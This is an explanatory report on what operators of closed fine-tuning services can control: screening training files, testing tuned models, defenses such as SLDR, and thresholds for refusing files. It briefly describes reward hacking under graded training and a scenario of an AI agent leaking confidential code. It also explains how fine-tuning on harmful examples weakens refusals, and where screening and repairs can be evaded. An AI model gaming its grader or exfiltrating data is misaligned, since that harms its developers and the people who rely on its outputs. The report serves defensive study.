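# What developers can still control when customers fine-tune closed AI models

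## Closed fine-tuning and the idea of a control action

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. A company might do it to get answers in a fixed format or in its house style. Some developers of large language models sell fine-tuning as a hosted product. The customer sends in examples, the seller trains a private version of a model on them, and the customer uses that version over the internet without receiving a copy. Because the model stays on the seller's machines, the seller can refuse the examples, test the result, watch how the customer uses it and switch it off. How useful these powers are depends a good deal on what the seller can see when it uses them.

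### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples. Developers first train the model on enormous collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The trained refusals, together with filters and other measures that limit harmful outputs, are the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, so it can change the refusals as well as the writing style.

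Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access that a developer can give. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second they can use it through an app, at the third through a programming interface, and at the fourth they can fine-tune it through that interface. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights. The sixth level adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

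Models on the first four levels are closed, meaning their weights stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud company it has chosen. Models from the fifth level up are open-weight. A fine-tuning service therefore gives outsiders about as much influence over a model as a developer can give without releasing the weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Theft would have much the same effect as publication, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

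### One job from upload to retirement

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft letters to claimants and signs up with a fine-tuning service. The company running the service, which may be the developer or a cloud company, is the operator. The steps here follow OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now closing to new jobs. Other services differ in detail.

**Upload.** The insurer supplies pairs of texts, each with the facts of a claim and a good claims handler's letter in reply. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and suggests starting with 50 carefully written ones. One person can read a dataset of that size in an afternoon. The insurer also keeps some pairs back for its own testing. After the upload, the operator holds the file. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date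 set by the customer, and it does not train its own models on them unless the customer opts in.

**Training.** The insurer names a base model (the model before this round of fine-tuning), the file to train on and the training method. The base model may be one that the insurer tuned earlier. The operator does the rest on its own machines, running the training and saving a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each full pass through the data. OpenAI keeps the last three checkpoints. The operator holds the tuned model's weights, and the insurer gets an identifier for calling the model.

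**Testing.** The insurer supplies the letters it kept back and compares drafts from the tuned model with drafts from the base model to see whether the letters got better. The operator tests for safety. OpenAI assesses each tuned model in 13 safety categories, including harassment, illicit advice, self-harm and violence, each with a pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. A required test of this kind is a deployment gate. The operator sets the thresholds and holds the results, which the insurer can view.

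During use, the insurer's software sends the model a prompt with the facts of each new claim, and the model returns a draft letter. The operator holds the weights and a temporary record of the traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out of those logs. An insurer that handles medical claims would have good reason to apply, and the operator would then have less information for detecting abuse.

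**Retirement.** OpenAI shuts down a tuned model on the same schedule as its base model. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models its guide lists for this kind of tuning, along with customers' tuned versions. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond that date. Otherwise the insurer must start again on another model with the letters it still has, because it has no weights to take elsewhere.

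When a cloud company is the operator, it keeps these holdings. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promises customers that their training data, prompts and outputs do not reach OpenAI. Microsoft also says that customers of its hosted fine-tuning can delete a tuned model but cannot download it. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a similar separation on Amazon's Bedrock service, where the models run in accounts that their developers cannot enter. This is good for the insurer's privacy, but the company that built the model, and presumably knows most about how it goes wrong, does not see what the insurer puts into it or gets out.

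### The control loop

Safety engineers already have a vocabulary for arrangements like this one. It comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could become dangerous, ideally before anyone builds it. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) STPA handbook starts from the observation that accidents can happen while every part works as designed. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the engines shut down while the craft was still 40 meters above the surface.

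STPA treats a case like this as a failure of control. A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions to keep something, called the controlled process, within safe limits. It influences the process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes the controller's process model as its "beliefs" about the process. The controller chooses actions based on those beliefs, so a false one, such as the lander's belief that it was on the ground, can lead to a harmful action even when the machinery works properly.

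In the insurer's job, the operator is the controller, and the controlled process is the training and use of the tuned model. Refusing a dataset is a control action. Scan results, test scores and usage logs are feedback. The process model consists of the operator's beliefs that the customer is an insurer, that the file contains claims letters, and that the tuned model still refuses what the base model refused. Any of these beliefs can be false even when every scanner works correctly.

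Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing control with obedience, since a process can ignore a controller's instruction. For example, a customer may go ahead with a use that the operator's terms forbid. Triggering an action is also different from controlling whoever carries it out. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it. Similarly, the insurer's upload may trigger a scan without giving the insurer authority over the operator. The handbook also describes flaws that become obvious once somebody draws the control loops, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safely. The cloud arrangement comes close to this flaw, because a developer deciding whether a model is fit for fine-tuning may not be able to see what customers' data has done to it.

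### Four ways to go wrong

Under the handbook's definition, a control action is unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, and a loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury, a failed mission or a dissatisfied customer. For a fine-tuning service, losses would include harm to a stranger through use of the tuned model, but also an insurer being unable to send its letters, so needless blocking is also a failure of control.

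Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. Each type has a counterpart in the insurer's job.

| Type | Automatic brakes | The insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | The brakes do not engage after landing | Someone with a stolen password adds harmful examples to the letters, and the operator accepts the file |
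| The action does harm | The brakes engage during takeoff | The operator blocks a harmless tuned model because its letters mention fatal crashes |
| The timing or order is wrong | The brakes engage too long after touchdown | The operator finishes its safety test a week after the first letters have gone out |
| The action is too short or too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The operator suspends the account over the stolen password and leaves it suspended for a month after the insurer has secured it |

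The blocked model in the second row is plausible. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which covers almost everything a personal-injury department writes. Whether the department's letters would fail depends on the test prompts and the threshold. A badly set threshold belongs in the same row, because the handbook classifies an action of the wrong strength, such as braking too weakly on landing, as one that does harm.

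Duration matters only for actions that continue over time, such as a suspension, which can last too long. Refusing a file is instantaneous, so its timing can only be too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, though they can be divided into subtypes.

They also insist on separating an unsafe action from its cause. "The operator approves a tuned model that gives dangerous advice" describes an unsafe action. One possible cause is that the test used the wrong questions, but the analyst looks for causes in a later step. Identifying the action first helps because it can have several causes, and removing only the first that comes to mind leaves the others in place. Thomas shows how to turn each unsafe action into a requirement. For the late test in the table, the requirement is that the operator must finish testing before it lets the customer call the model.

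STPA is a worst-case method and does not assign probabilities. It can show that a dataset screen might miss harmful examples, but finding out how often requires measurement. The main measure for missing actions is the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that a check flags. For needless actions, it is the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the check wrongly flags.

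### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius (2025) tried the method on a different problem in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, where an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with an AI company's internal research and might send confidential code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) for this scenario. Mylius took one loss (stolen intellectual property) and one hazard (the agent transmitting sensitive data), mapped who controls whom, listed unsafe control actions of all four types, and traced four of those actions to possible causes.

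One of the four was a late shutdown, which in Mylius's scenario happens without any technical component failing. The security team detects an attempt to leak code but leaves the agent running because the company wants the research finished. The staff tell themselves closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers anyway. An operator that risks losing a large customer could face the same temptation, although Mylius did not look at fine-tuning services.

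The study found causes that the earlier sketch had not spelled out. This is limited support for the method, because the sketch never aimed to be exhaustive and Mylius grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study was also a paper exercise, and a trial on a real system remains future work. Mylius cites practical evidence from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a software service. Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, is that finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

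STPA uses "control" more broadly than AI safety research does, to mean any constraint on a process. In AI safety research, "AI control" usually means safeguards against a model that may be working against its developer. In a fine-tuning service, problems may just as easily start with a customer or an honest mistake.

### The actions an operator keeps

Screening, testing and monitoring are strictly speaking sources of feedback, and the control action is what the operator does with the result. In the order in which they first arise during a job, the operator can:

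1. limit which models it offers for tuning, to which customers and with which training methods;
2. screen the training data and refuse a dataset;
3. test the tuned model and hold it back if it fails the deployment gate;
4. audit a job by comparing the data, the base model and the tuned model, and reject the result;
5. check prompts and outputs during use (runtime monitoring) and block some of them;
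6. warn, restrict or suspend an account;
7. withdraw the tuned model, the base model or the customer's access (revocation).

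## Limits set before training: models, customers, methods and training recipe

An operator first exercises control before the customer uploads anything, when it decides which models to offer for tuning, to whom and by which methods. It can set these limits without a dataset to inspect or a tuned model to test, but they are blunt. If it withdraws a model from tuning, it turns away legitimate customers, such as an insurer, along with anyone who intends harm.

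### Which models customers can tune

OpenAI appears to have reduced the models customers can fine-tune to two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, in versions from April 2025. In mid-2026 customers could train these two and GPT-4.1 nano on example answers, and could tune o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, by another method. GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retirements. By November 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* linked to a guide for GPT-6.2, so the models open to tuning were about 19 months behind the newest one.

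Microsoft has offered more of OpenAI's models for fine-tuning than OpenAI itself has. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the three GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini and GPT-5. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, about 15 months before GPT-6.2. Microsoft also listed four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but customers could fine-tune those elsewhere even if Microsoft left them off the list.

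As of December 2025, Google Cloud let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three lighter or older models. Amazon's Bedrock service began offering tuning of Anthropic's Claude in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that business customers could still tune Gemini and Claude through these two clouds. Both developers have since released newer models. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of model retirements, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's Gemini API, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as Anthropic's replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unless Google and Amazon have added newer models to their tuning services, their customers are also tuning models at least a generation behind the latest.

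An older base model roughly limits what a tuned model can do, because a few hundred examples mostly redirect abilities the model already has. The lag therefore limits harm to some degree, whether or not anyone intended it to. But OpenAI describes its newer models as safer as well as more capable, so a customer who tunes an old model also starts from older safeguards.

A limit on which models customers can fine-tune also works only if every operator that holds the weights enforces it. In February 2026 Microsoft announced that current customers could continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that from April it would be the only company offering this. It invited everyone else to bring their training data over by March 31 and said their existing OpenAI code would work. Customers could therefore still train these models through Microsoft after OpenAI stopped offering the service.

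### OpenAI's closing timetable

OpenAI is closing its service to new fine-tuning jobs in three steps.

| Date | Who loses the ability to start a job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini retire eight days after the last cut-off, so a customer who trains a model on the final day can use it for about a week.

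In an email to developers quoted by Sawers, OpenAI explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting them is cheaper and faster than tuning, and that it sees fewer uses that need tuning at all. None of these reasons concerns safety. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, told followers that fine-tuning does work but is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for both sellers and buyers. OpenAI has also confirmed that it will not add models during the wind-down, which explains why no model from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 series has joined the two that remain.

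The closure still works as a control action, since nobody can misuse a tuning service that does not take jobs. It would be an odd safety measure, though. The first two steps sort customers by their account history. An organization that tuned a model in 2025 and used it every week kept its access, whatever it was doing with the model, while a hospital that signed up on May 8 got none. Sawers also notes that teams can still tune open-weight models. Customers who do so will train models with no operator reading the data or testing the result.

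### Which customers qualify

Microsoft is more deliberate about who can tune GPT-5, its strongest tunable model. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 tuning from preview to general availability, but customers must still request access and be approved. Approved customers get compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement. The announcement doesn't include the criteria for approval, so it is hard to judge how useful the step is. Approval lets an operator ask who a customer is and what the model is for, but it reduces risk only if somebody checks the answers. It may equally be a way to ration computing capacity.

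Microsoft lets a customer's employees with the "Foundry User" role train models, but only those with the "Foundry Owner" role can deploy them. A thief who trained a harmful model with a claims handler's stolen password would still need an owner to deploy it. If an owner has chosen automatic deployment, however, the model is deployed once training succeeds, without waiting for a person to act. Because the insurer assigns these roles itself, they protect it from intruders and careless staff but don't protect the public from a dishonest customer.

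### What each training method can change

The operator also chooses which training methods to offer for each model. Three are common, and they differ in how much the operator can tell from the customer's file about what the model will learn.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. For each prompt *x* with an example answer *y*, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer, so the model becomes more likely to write what the customer wrote. OpenAI recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, fixed formats and correcting failures to follow instructions. Customers can use it to teach nearly anything they can write down, including answers that the base model would refuse to give, but the operator has all of these answers before training starts.

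Direct preference optimization trains a model on comparisons. The insurer might supply two draft letters for each claim and mark the one it prefers, and the training makes the preferred draft more likely relative to the other. Windows Report's *Azure AI just made GPT-4.1 fine-tuning faster and more accessible* lists tone, safety and style among the things customers can adjust this way. A customer could also make the model less safe by marking the more careful answer as the worse one. The operator is in a fairly good position to notice this, because the file contains both answers and shows which one the customer rejected.

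In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader. The model writes its own answers, the grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be an exact-match check, a piece of code, another language model or a service that returns a score. Microsoft (2026) recommends the method for tasks with checkable results, such as calling software tools correctly, enforcing a business rule or extracting data from documents, and advises against it for style or tone. The method would suit training the insurer's model to find the right payout limit in a policy, but not to write kinder letters.

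Graded training gives an operator less to read in advance. The file may hold only questions and reference answers, and what the model learns from them depends on the grader, so an operator that screened only the file would miss most of what the model is being taught. Honest customers can also train the wrong behavior by accident. Microsoft warns of "reward hacking", where the model finds answers that score well without doing the task. If the insurer's grader gave points for citing a policy clause, the model might learn to cite clauses that have nothing to do with the claim. Microsoft's suggested remedies include testing on varied real cases, giving partial credit for several qualities at once, and requiring important intermediate steps.

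On the May 2026 list, Microsoft let customers fine-tune GPT-4o mini only on example answers, GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models on example answers or preferences, and o4-mini and GPT-5 only on graded answers. Customers fine-tuning the most capable models therefore used the method whose files reveal the least. This may be one reason for the approval step on GPT-5, though Microsoft does not say so.

### Settings and adapters

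Customers can also adjust some training settings. Microsoft lets them set the number of passes through the data, the batch size (how many examples the training handles at once, up to 256) and a multiplier for the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the weights. It caps files at 512 MB. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples and by default guarantees each project only one tuning job at a time. The cap on simultaneous jobs slows down anyone who wants to try many variations. The size limits seem to exist for operational reasons rather than safety, because a customer can damage a model's refusals with far fewer than 10 million examples.

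Operators can restrict fine-tuning more tightly through the training method. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, which is a large grid of numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices *B* and *A* and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (8 columns in *B* and 8 rows in *A*), *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Google Cloud lets customers choose an adapter size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

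Microsoft uses LoRA for its speed and low cost, but a small adapter can't be relied on for safety. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, used LoRA to tune several small open-weight models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Afterwards, 49.4% of one model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Adapters are useful in practice because the operator can switch one on or off without changing the base model, and some repairs depend on this.

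### Defenses built into the training

Because the operator runs the training, it can change the recipe without the customer's help. It can mix its own examples of safe answers into the customer's file, or alternate between the customer's task and safety training. It can freeze the parts of the model that matter most for refusals, so that training on the customer's data cannot change them. Or it can run the training as the customer asked and repair the model afterwards.

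Operators have a reason to do this even for customers they trust. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks and defenses before, during and after tuning, and tested representative ones under the same conditions. They found that even harmless examples can weaken the safeguards of an instruction-tuned model, so the insurer's letters could do some damage unintentionally. They also found that a defense designed for one stage rarely held up against attacks from another, and that results varied by model.

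Zhang and colleagues compared seven defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The customer's task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 examples, of which between 0% and 20% were harmful. They then measured the share of its answers to harmful prompts that a separate classifier model judged unsafe, and its accuracy on the film reviews. These are the averages across the mixtures.

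| Defense | What the operator does | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains on the file as supplied | 11.54% | 92.39% |
| Lisa | Alternates between safety training and the task | 1.70% | 74.17% |
| STAR-DSS | Adjusts the training objective for safety | 1.52% | 85.48% |
| BDS | Scores the training examples for safety | 1.68% | 91.79% |
| Antidote | Removes harmful weights after training | 1.50% | 84.86% |
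| Panacea | Perturbs the weights after training | 5.20% | 89.29% |
| One-shot FT | Retrains on very little safety data afterwards | 4.14% | 90.55% |
| SLDR | Retrains two layers and uses them selectively | 0.08% | 92.32% |

Lisa's accuracy is poor for a task where guessing would get about half the answers right. An operator that applied Lisa to every job would prevent a lot of harm but also damage a lot of legitimate work. The effect on accuracy varies by task. On school mathematics problems, the model tuned with Lisa scored 76.7%, higher than the undefended model's 72.1%. An operator would have to measure the effect on the kinds of work its own customers do.

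### SLDR step by step

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. SLDR, short for "selective layers recovery and dynamic routing", first finds which layers affect refusals.

1. **Probe the layers.** Before any customer tunes the model, the operator takes one layer at a time and multiplies its weights by 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Each time it counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses, such as a question about how to "kill time". The layer's score is (refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) ÷ the size of the change, taking the larger of the two results. Layer 13 scored +200, which could mean 20 extra refusals for a 10% change. Its neighbor, layer 12, scored −185, so strengthening it made the model refuse less.
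2. **Pick two layers.** The operator selects the layer with the highest score and the layer with the lowest.
3. **Train for the customer.** The operator runs the customer's job in the ordinary way. If the file contains harmful examples, the tuned model comes out with weakened refusals.
4. **Train a repair.** The operator freezes everything else and trains a second adapter on the two chosen layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers.
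5. **Route each prompt.** During use, the operator looks at the numbers that the highest-scoring layer produces for a new prompt and compares them with stored results for known harmful and known harmless prompts. If the new prompt is closer on average to the harmful set, the repair adapter switches on. Otherwise the customer's tuned model answers as if nothing had happened.

The probing requires 128 scaled versions of the model, but an operator needs to do it only once per base model. The last step keeps the customer's loss of accuracy small, because film reviews rarely resemble requests for help with a crime.

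Zhang and colleagues found similar results across the four models they tested, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. In the worst case, a Mistral model, the repair reduced unsafe answers from 49.4% to 0.1%. On a programming task, it reduced them from 11.8% to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 59.76%. Even when every training example was harmful, the repaired Llama model gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% without the repair.

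These numbers may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The harmful training examples, the repair examples and the main test all come from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, so the test material closely resembled the repair examples. On three other sets of harmful prompts, unsafe answers fell from 11–16% to 1–2%, a large improvement but a smaller one than on the main test. The method gave little protection against prompts written to evade safeguards, and nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those OpenAI or Google sells.

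The choice of layers may also matter less than the name suggests. When Zhang and colleagues repaired other layers instead of the selected pair, the Mistral model gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the selected pair. On a Qwen model, which started at only 3.2%, the rates were 0.9% and 0.2%. Most of the safety gain seems to come from the 100 safe answers, wherever the operator applies them, although the researchers call it essential to repair both selected layers. Routing has a clearer effect. On a news-sorting task, accuracy was 72.7% with the repair permanently on and 84.3% with routing, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

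Routing leaves the damaged model in place, so a harmful prompt that the router misclassifies as harmless goes to the version with weakened refusals. The defense also works only while the operator serves the model, because a customer with its own copy of the weights could leave out the repair adapter and the router. SLDR is therefore better suited to a closed service than to open weights, although the experiments used open-weight models.

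### Anthropic's claim for Claude 3 Haiku

Anthropic has made a broader promise with less public evidence. When it announced tuning of Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock in July 2024, it stated that its technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. The announcement included figures for usefulness, such as a rise in accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% in a test on moderating internet forum comments. But it did not describe the technique or give the rate of harmful outputs before and after tuning.

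The claim may well be true. Anthropic may have used any of the defenses above, and it had opened only the smallest model of the family to tuning. But outsiders could not verify the claim, and a good task score cannot replace the missing figure. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 without a defense, making one in five training examples harmful barely changed its accuracy on film reviews, from 92.4% to 92.6%, but raised the share of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 20.9%.

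## Screening the training data

An operator's next chance to stop a job comes when the customer uploads the training file. If the operator refuses the file, it spends nothing on training and no harmful model is created. But the operator has to predict from the text what a model will learn from it. A file can hold thousands of examples, so operators use software to check most of them.

### Scoring each example

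The software is usually a classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to sort text into categories. It reads each line of the file, such as one of the insurer's claims with its letter, and estimates whether the text falls into any category of harm. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). These categories overlap with the 13 in OpenAI's test of tuned models but are not identical to them.

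Microsoft's classifiers grade the severity of four types of harm: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* gives a scale from 0 to 7 for each type, and one text can score on several. Microsoft merges neighboring grades into four levels, called safe, low, medium and high. These examples come from Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*.

| Level | Violence | Self-harm |
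|---|---|---|
| Safe | Technical specifications of sporting guns | First-aid tips and medical information |
| Low | Restrained mentions of violent acts and death | A person's own experience, including a search for professional help |
| Medium | Neutral historical references to genocide; instructions for attacking people | Advice on how to injure oneself |
| High | Terrorist propaganda; plans for an attack | Instructions for suicide, or praise of it |

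The classifier flags anything rated at or above a set threshold, so a medium threshold flags anything rated medium or high. The insurer's letters about fatal crashes would probably be rated safe or low and pass, though a stricter threshold might flag some of them.

The medium row for violence shows a weakness of the four-level scale. A history teacher's file on the Holocaust can get the same rating as a file of instructions for attacking people, so no threshold on that scale would accept the first and refuse the second. The finer scale may separate some of these cases.

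Accuracy also varies by type of harm. OpenAI reports it as the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful and recall is the detection rate. A stricter threshold usually catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The area summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The two lower scores are a concern because much of the danger from a model with weakened refusals lies in the instructions it will give. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024 and do not convert into a false positive rate.

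Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Japanese and Portuguese, and warns that detection and false positive rates may differ in other languages.

### Microsoft's data check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a procedure that, as of November 2025, covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training starts, the service checks the customer's data for the same four types of harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. Microsoft then sends the customer a list of the types of harm, asks for corrected data, and does not charge for the job. If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and tests it before the customer can deploy it.

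Customers cannot change the thresholds, and any custom content filters they have for everyday use of a model do not affect the data check. This prevents a dishonest customer from switching the check off, but it also means that honest customers cannot adjust it. Microsoft does not give the severity level in its description, or say whether a single line above that level is enough to fail the job.

Microsoft also does not store training data for these evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether the tuned model can be deployed. That protects the insurer's claimants, but it presumably leaves Microsoft with less to examine when a customer disputes a refusal to deploy.

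The description of the harm check names only older models. Microsoft's May 2026 guide also covers GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and there Microsoft describes automatic checks on the format, encoding and size of uploaded files. The harm check may well apply to these two newer models too.

### What OpenAI, Amazon and Google document

A developer may screen training data without documenting it. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that training data would pass through its moderation tool and a second system powered by GPT-4. In its current guide, OpenAI explains how it tests the tuned model but doesn't mention screening the training file. The guide alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has dropped the check.

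OpenAI was still blocking developers' fine-tuning files in 2025. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that was active until October that year, one developer quoted a notice that the moderation system had blocked a file because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it attempted to create outputs that violated them. The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples and may also judge the purpose of the file as a whole. OpenAI has not explained how many flagged examples it allows.

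AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* describes an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. Amazon advises these customers to compare their data with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. Amazon is therefore enforcing Anthropic's rules on files that Anthropic cannot see. Amazon gives no categories or thresholds for the tests.

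A second AWS list, *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, covers access, permissions and file formats but doesn't mention refusals for harmful content, so a customer could easily miss that the test exists. Amazon may run similar tests on training data for other developers' models. It reserves the right, in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, to use automated detection of activity that breaks its own terms or a model provider's, and that wording is broad enough to include training files.

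Google's position is the least clear, as the three sources cited here do not establish whether it screens training examples for harm. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* specifies a file format and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The filters described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* act on prompts and outputs while a model is in use. A reply in the forum thread *Vertex AI tuning job for gemini 2.0stuck at running for 16 hours* mentions a "Validating dataset" stage, but this stage may check only the format.

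An operator may keep a check secret so that nobody can design a file to pass it, or the documentation may be incomplete. Either way, outsiders can neither credit the operator with an unconfirmed control nor conclude that it is missing.

### How many flags to allow

Microsoft's rule could mean that one bad line is enough to reject a file, while OpenAI's message implies that some bad lines are allowed. The choice between these rules makes a large difference even with a very good classifier.

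Suppose the insurer uploads 1,000 harmless lines, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless lines. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An operator that rejects a file on any flag would therefore refuse this one about 63% of the time. For a file of *n* lines, a false-flag rate of *p* and an allowance of *k* flags, the chance of a refusal is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*,

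where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* lines out of *n*. With three flags allowed, the chance of refusing the insurer falls to about 2%.

If 10 of the 1,000 lines are harmful and the classifier has a 50% chance of catching each one, an operator that rejects the file on any flag will still refuse it more than 99.9% of the time. That falls to about 91% if the operator allows up to three flags.

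| Flags allowed | Harmless file refused | File with 10 harmful lines refused | Same file, if the classifier catches all 10 or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 99.96% | 81% |
| 1 | 26% | 99.6% | 63% |
| 3 | 2% | 91% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 60% | 50% |

The harmful lines alone would produce four or more flags only 83% of the time. False flags on the other 990 lines raise that to 91%.

The first two columns of results assume independence, meaning that a flag on one line does not change the chance of a flag on another. Flags in real files are not independent. The insurer's letters reuse the same phrases, so a classifier that misreads one of them may misread 40, and the file would then exceed an allowance of three flags. Harmful lines written for one purpose also tend to resemble each other. The last column assumes the extreme case of this for the harmful lines, and detection with three flags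 allowed falls to only slightly above 50%.

A fixed allowance also makes operators more likely to refuse long files that are harmless. At the same false-flag rate, a harmless file of 10,000 lines would get about 10 flags, and an operator that allowed three flags would refuse it 99% of the time. Allowing a fixed share of lines to be flagged would solve this, but a long file could contain more harmful lines before the operator refused it.

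The best number of flags to allow depends partly on what happens after a file is flagged. If 10 in every 1,000 such files were harmful, an operator that allowed no flags would refuse about 636 files, including all 10 harmful ones. An operator that allowed three flags would refuse about 28, including nine harmful ones. Staff could plausibly read 28 files before making a final decision, and that review might be more useful than stopping one more harmful file.

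### Complaints about refused files

The operators do not publish how often they refuse harmless files, so the public evidence is mostly complaints. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic who wanted to classify political debate reported that OpenAI refused a file for GPT-4o mini after accepting the same task for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also refused the academic's second attempt, using a public research dataset of political tweets. Another developer ran 900 examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still refused the rest. In a post under the same title, a developer described cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

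Other complaints are similar. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare developer wrote that OpenAI's check had flagged lines from a file based on scientific papers, although the public tool passed them. Cohen (2024) reported in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Microsoft's service had rejected training data for violence even after it was filtered with OpenAI's tool. Some of that data was dialogue from films and television.

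The mismatch with the public tool puzzled developers, but it has plausible explanations. OpenAI announced two screening systems in 2023, and the one powered by GPT-4 could refuse a file that the public tool passes. If OpenAI allows some flagged lines in a file, that would explain the opposite case, in which a developer in the first thread got examples accepted that the public tool had flagged. Microsoft uses its own classifiers and categories, so passing OpenAI's tool is weak evidence that a file will pass Microsoft's check.

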